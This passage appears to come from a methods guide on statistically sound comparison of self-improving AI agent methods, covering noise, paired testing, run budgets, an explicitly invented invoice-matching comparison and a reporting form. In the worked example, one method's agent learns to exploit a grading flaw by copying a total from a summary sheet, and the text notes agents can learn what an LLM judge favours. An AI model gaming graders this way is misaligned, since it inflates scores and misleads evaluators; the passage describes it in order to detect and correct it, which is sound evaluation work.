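Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. (This Wang is not the lead author of the held-out experiment.) Wang points out that running a model repeatedly on the same questions can't reveal data noise. Data noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those questions, but most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability that extends to other questions.

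A paired comparison reduces the problem by testing both agents on the same tasks and comparing their results on each one. Suppose that, on 34 all-or-nothing tasks, three are solved only by the evolved agent, two are solved only by the starting agent, and the other 29 come out the same. The gain is one task, or 2.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 12 points, but the paired differences give 6.6. If only one task had changed, the paired standard error would be 2.9. Pairing therefore helps most when the agents are similar, as they often are before and after an update.

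Pairing works best when combined with repeated rollouts. Wang estimates that without either technique, two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the result to be significant. Using one lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the comparisons he examined, prediction noise was larger than paired data noise, so extra rollouts were worthwhile.

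But the remaining error still sets a limit. Let ω be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the true difference between two methods. With T test tasks, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

2(τ² + σ²/M)/N + ω²/T,

where M is the number of tests per update. More runs or rollouts shrink only the first term. Even if that term were zero, detecting 3.4 points with 80% power would take about 68 tasks if ω is 10 points and about 272 if it is 20. Zeng and colleagues' 53 test tasks would not be enough in either case, however many times each method ran.

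### Dividing a fixed budget

The first choice is between more runs and more tests of each finished update. If one evolution run costs C_run and one pass through the test tasks costs C_test, the most efficient number of tests per update is

M = (σ/τ) · √(C_run / C_test).

For GEPA on Terminal-Bench, an evolution run takes up to 128 rollouts and a test pass takes 53. The table shows four ways to use about 5,000 rollouts, based on the values of σ and τ that Zeng and colleagues measured with two models. The table leaves out the error from the choice of tasks.

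| Evolution runs | Tests per update | Standard error with GPT-5.6 Terra | Standard error with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Testing one update 91 times is the worst choice for both models, because it measures only one outcome of the method, however precisely. With Terra, runs produce updates of similar quality (τ = 1.4), so testing each update four times is best. With Luna, update quality varies much more between runs, so the organisers should use almost all of their budget for new runs.

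A rollout on a new task reduces both the rollout noise and the error from the choice of tasks, while another rollout on an old task reduces only the rollout noise. If the success rate is 63% and half of the variance is between tasks, 200 tasks with one rollout each give a standard error of 3.4 points for a single agent's score, while 50 tasks with four rollouts each give 5.4 points. Similarly, using a new task order for each run samples more of the possible variation than repeating one order.

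This suggests the following procedure:

1. Decide the smallest difference that would change anyone's choice of method.
2. Run each method three or four times as a pilot and test each update at least twice, to get rough values of σ and τ.
3. Use every suitable test task once before adding repeats, and give all methods the same tasks.
4. Give each run its own random order of learning tasks, and use the same set of orders for every method. Report the default order separately if deployment will follow a similar one. If tasks can leave changes behind on a website, test the starting agent in each order too.
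5. Spend the rest of the budget according to the formula for M. When τ is uncertain, more runs are the safer choice.
6. Analyse the differences task by task, and treat each evolution run as one observation. Sixteen tests of one update don't count as 16 runs.

Comparing more methods takes more runs of each. Four methods form six pairs, so keeping the overall chance of a false difference at 5% raises the number of runs per method on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about 35. Zeng and colleagues report using about 43 million tokens for one evolution run there, so two methods with 23 runs each would need about 2 billion tokens before any testing. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for a pass through WebArena, so the 21 runs behind the WebArena table above cost roughly $525, not counting the extra cost of memory.

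If the budget can't cover the necessary runs, comparing fewer methods is better than running every method once. The organisers can also report the difference between methods with its interval and leave them unranked.

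## A worked comparison from benchmark choice to reported result

The methods, benchmarks and scores in this section are invented. Suppose an accounting firm is choosing between two self-improving agent methods, A and B. Its agents will do work such as matching invoices to payments and checking stock lists against delivery notes, which requires finding entries that disagree across several files. Both methods start from the same harness and use the same model to run the agent and write updates.

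### Choosing among three benchmarks

The organisers start with three candidate benchmarks and run the starting agent on each.

The first has form-filling tasks, and the starting agent already scores 95%. The organisers reject it because two good methods would both end up near 100%. Real benchmarks can also leave little room for improvement. When Zeng and colleagues ran Gemini-3.7-flash on ALFWorld, it started at 96.3%, and the best of four methods brought it to 97.0%.

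The second benchmark consists of questions about contracts. The starting agent scores 48%, and a pilot run of either method raises this to about 68%. Both methods' updates include an instruction to answer with only a figure or date. When the organisers add just this one-sentence instruction to the starting agent, it scores 66%, so the instruction accounts for 18 of the roughly 20 points gained. The firm doesn't need this instruction because its staff can read answers in full sentences. The organisers reject this benchmark too, because only about 2 points are left to distinguish the methods.

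They might have rejected the benchmark even if the rule had been useful, like the rule about placeholders on PUPA, because a method that finds only that one rule will tie with a method that finds much more.

The third benchmark has 500 tasks in which the agent lists the unpaid invoices. The starting agent scores 58%, but the grader checks only their total, which the agent can often copy from a summary sheet. The organisers make the grader check the list too, which lowers the starting score to 52% and leaves 48 points of headroom.

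Headroom alone wouldn't justify keeping the benchmark. OfficeQA's official evaluation left 35 to 39 points of headroom, but the text-based methods that Zeng and colleagues reran on it gained almost nothing. The organisers therefore run each method once more with the repaired grader, see gains of several points, and keep the benchmark.

They then split the tasks by client before the main runs, so that no client's invoices appear in both the learning and test tasks. Zhao and colleagues similarly set aside their held-out tasks before building the stream the agent learned from.

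### Why the ranking reverses

The table shows the average gains in points. In the first row, the methods learn with the released grader. In the other rows, they learn again from scratch with the repaired grader, and the organisers test the same finished updates in all three conditions.

| Test | Starting score | Gain of A | Gain of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, released version | 58 | 9.0 | 6.5 | −2.5 |
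| Invoices, repaired grader and changed protocol | 52 | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 |
| Stock lists (different task, same ability) | 49 | 1.0 | 4.5 | +3.5 |
| Staff rotas (another domain) | 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |

On the released version, A's updates include an instruction to copy the total from the summary sheet. With the repaired grader and the original protocol, A gains 5.0 points and B 6.0. The repair reduces A's gain by 4.0 points and B's by only 0.5.

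The protocol change renames the files and shuffles their order. In the released version the bank statement always comes first, and with A's new updates the agent looks for payments in the first file. The change therefore lowers A's score by another 2.0 points. With B's updates the agent identifies the statement by its contents, so B loses nothing. A 2.0-point drop is realistic, since HarnessEvolve lost more than twice as much in the coding experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

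Most of A's remaining gain comes from facts about invoices, such as which suppliers add a delivery charge, and these don't help with stock lists. B's updates describe a procedure: list every unmatched entry, look for several small entries that add up to a large one, then recheck the total. The procedure also works on stock lists, although B loses 1.5 points because some of its advice concerns bank fees. Rotas have no entries to match, so only the rechecking helps there.

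Differences in headroom can't explain the smaller gains, because the starting scores in the last three rows are nearly the same. B's gain on stock lists shows that an agent can learn something useful for them from the invoice tasks, so A's gain of 1.0 there reflects a weakness in A, not in the test.

The ranking already reverses in the second row, where the agent still does the same invoice tasks. A would still have ranked first on a held-out set of invoices with the old grader and file order.

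### What 15 runs can settle

Suppose that both methods have a run-to-run standard deviation of τ = 3 points and evaluation noise of σ = 2. Zeng and colleagues measured exactly these values for GEPA on ALFWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra. With M tests of each update, the earlier formula for the number of runs becomes

N = 2 · (2.8/Δ)² · (τ² + σ²/M).

For the 3.5-point lead on stock lists with one test per update, this gives 2 × 0.8² × 13 = 16.6, which rounds up to 17 runs. With four tests per update, the last factor falls from 13 to 10, and 13 runs are enough.

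| B's lead | Runs with one test per update | Runs with four tests | Runs with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| 3.0 points | 23 | 18 | 16 |
| 1.5 points | 91 | 70 | 63 |

Extra tests save few runs here because most of the variation comes from the runs themselves. On the real Terminal-Bench, where repeated tests vary more than runs do, Zeng and colleagues calculate that many tests per update would reduce the number of runs from 23 to about 3 for a 3.4-point lead. In the invented comparison, four tests per update are cheaper than one only if an evolution run costs more than nine passes through the test tasks. (If a run costs R and a test pass costs T, the condition is 10(R + 4T) < 13(R + T), which simplifies to R > 9T.)

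The calculation treats the leads in the table as the true ones, which nobody knows in advance in a real comparison. It also depends heavily on τ. If τ were 4 instead of 3, the 3.5-point lead would need 22 runs with four tests each.

The firm can afford 15 runs of each method, with four tests per update. Suppose the measured gains match the table. The standard error of B's lead is then

√(2 × 10 / 15) = 1.15 points,

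and the 95% interval extends about 2.4 points to either side.

| Test | B's measured lead | 95% interval | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, repaired and changed | 3.0 | 0.6 to 5.4 | B above A |
| Stock lists | 3.5 | 1.1 to 5.9 | B above A |
| Staff rotas | 1.5 | −0.9 to 3.9 | none |

One method may still be better on rotas, even though the methods aren't ranked there. If B's true lead is 1.5 points, 15 runs would detect it only about one time in four.

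With 60 tests of the starting agent, the interval for the gain on rotas is 0.2 to 3.8 points for B and −1.3 to 2.3 for A. The interval for the difference between the two gains includes zero, so these results don't show that B's updates transfer to rotas better than A's, even though only B's interval excludes zero.

More runs on the released version would have made the organisers more confident in the wrong choice. With 15 runs, A's lead of 2.5 points would have had an interval of 0.1 to 4.9, and they would have declared A the winner.

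These intervals describe the particular test tasks. To extend the result to other stock lists, suppose B's true lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points and the test has 300 tasks. This adds 15²/300 = 0.75 to a variance of 1.33 and widens the interval for stock lists to between 0.6 and 6.4 points. The organisers can then write:

> With the same model, starting harness and budget, method B improved the agent by 3.5 points more than method A on stock-list tasks (95% interval 0.6 to 6.4, 15 runs per method). On staff rotas, B's lead of 1.5 points is too uncertain to rank the methods. A gained more than B on the released invoice benchmark, but that advantage depended on a grading flaw and the order of the files.

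The first sentence names stock lists because the organisers tested only one related task, and in only one direction.

Ranking the methods on rotas would take 70 runs each. As a less demanding supplement, Zeng and colleagues suggest testing the proposer and the selector separately. To test the proposers, the organisers would compare the average quality of the best of K candidates from each method. To test the selectors, they would give both the same pool of candidates and compare the quality of their choices. This could reveal which part of a method is weak, but it doesn't replace a comparison of the complete methods.

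### A one-page reporting form

The form below has a row for each decision that could change the ranking. The last column contains the entries for the invented comparison.

| Item | What to report | Invented comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the intended use, and the main test chosen before any results | choosing a method for checking records; main test: stock lists |
| Task sets | the size and source of each set, how and when the organisers split them | 120 learning, 80 selection and 300 test tasks on invoices, split by client before the main runs; 300 tasks each on stock lists and rotas |
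| Shortcut checks | flaws in the grader, repairs, the result of the one-rule test, and whether the methods ran again after repairs | grader ignored the list of invoices; repaired, both methods rerun; best single rule recovers 1.5 of B's 6.0 points |
| Shift | what changes in each test, with the starting score and every gain | the four rows of the table of gains |
| Budgets | rollouts, tokens, money, time and human help per run, including selection and rejected updates | at most 400 rollouts and 15 million tokens; same prices and machines; no human edits |
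| Runs | runs per method, tests per update, task orders, the rule for choosing the final update, and versions tried on the test | 15 runs, 4 tests each; same 15 task orders for both; last accepted update; one version of each method |
| Uncertainty | τ and σ, and an interval for each lead that includes the choice of tasks | τ = 3, σ = 2; stock lists 3.5 (0.6 to 6.4); rotas 1.5 (−1.4 to 4.4), unranked |

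The organisers should also publish a record of which run produced which score. Testing 30 updates four times in three conditions takes 360 passes through the test tasks, so it would be easy to pair an update with the wrong scores. In GDPevo, Zhou and colleagues give every learning and test attempt its own identifier, workspace and trace. They also keep the agent that runs the evaluation fixed, because a weaker one might misplace files or match skills to the wrong attempts.

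### What recent surveys ask for

Three surveys from 2026 recommend what to report. The most detailed lists come from Ren and colleagues, who cover self-improving agents in general, and from *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Topic | Ren and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the agent before learning | a frozen agent with the same tools, budget and chances to repair its work |
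| Final tasks | held out, with private or newly written tasks as safeguards | separate from learning and selection, and split by repository, date or type of bug |
| Progress | the whole learning curve instead of the peak | scores on earlier and later groups of tasks at several checkpoints |
| Damage | how often the agent fails tasks it used to solve | the same, next to how often it solves new ones |
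| Costs | computation, tool calls, time and human input | costs next to gains |
| Repetition | average and variance over several random seeds | several task orders |

The third survey, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, asks for less. Its authors, Zhou and colleagues, want studies to share their task organisation, feedback conditions and scoring rules, and to report each score together with the gain over the same system before improvement. (The lead authors of GDPevo and of these two surveys are three different people named Zhou.)

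The surveys' baselines differ most when an agent gets several attempts or keeps learning during the test, because evaluators then need a frozen agent with the same number of retries to distinguish the effects of learning and retrying. In the invented comparison, every agent gets one attempt per task and does not update during the test, so the starting agent is already the frozen baseline.

The form has no row for learning curves or for tasks the agent can no longer solve, because the firm will freeze its harness after choosing a method. A form for an agent that keeps learning should include both. The rates of newly solved and newly failed tasks should also be compared with those of an unchanging agent, because even without changing, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task will, on average, newly solve 25% of the tasks and newly fail another 25% on a second test.

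When a language model does the grading, Ren and colleagues ask researchers to publish its version, prompt and scoring rubric, and to report the judge's costs separately from the agent's. They also want the final scores to come from a different judge than the one used for updates, since an agent can learn what one judge scores highly. These details belong in the form's rows for shortcut checks and budgets.

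Ren and colleagues discuss variance between seeds but leave it out of their final list of recommended items. The list also omits shortcut checks, although elsewhere they recommend testing changed prompts with paraphrases and different formatting. A study could therefore run each method once on the released invoice benchmark, report everything on the list, and still recommend method A.
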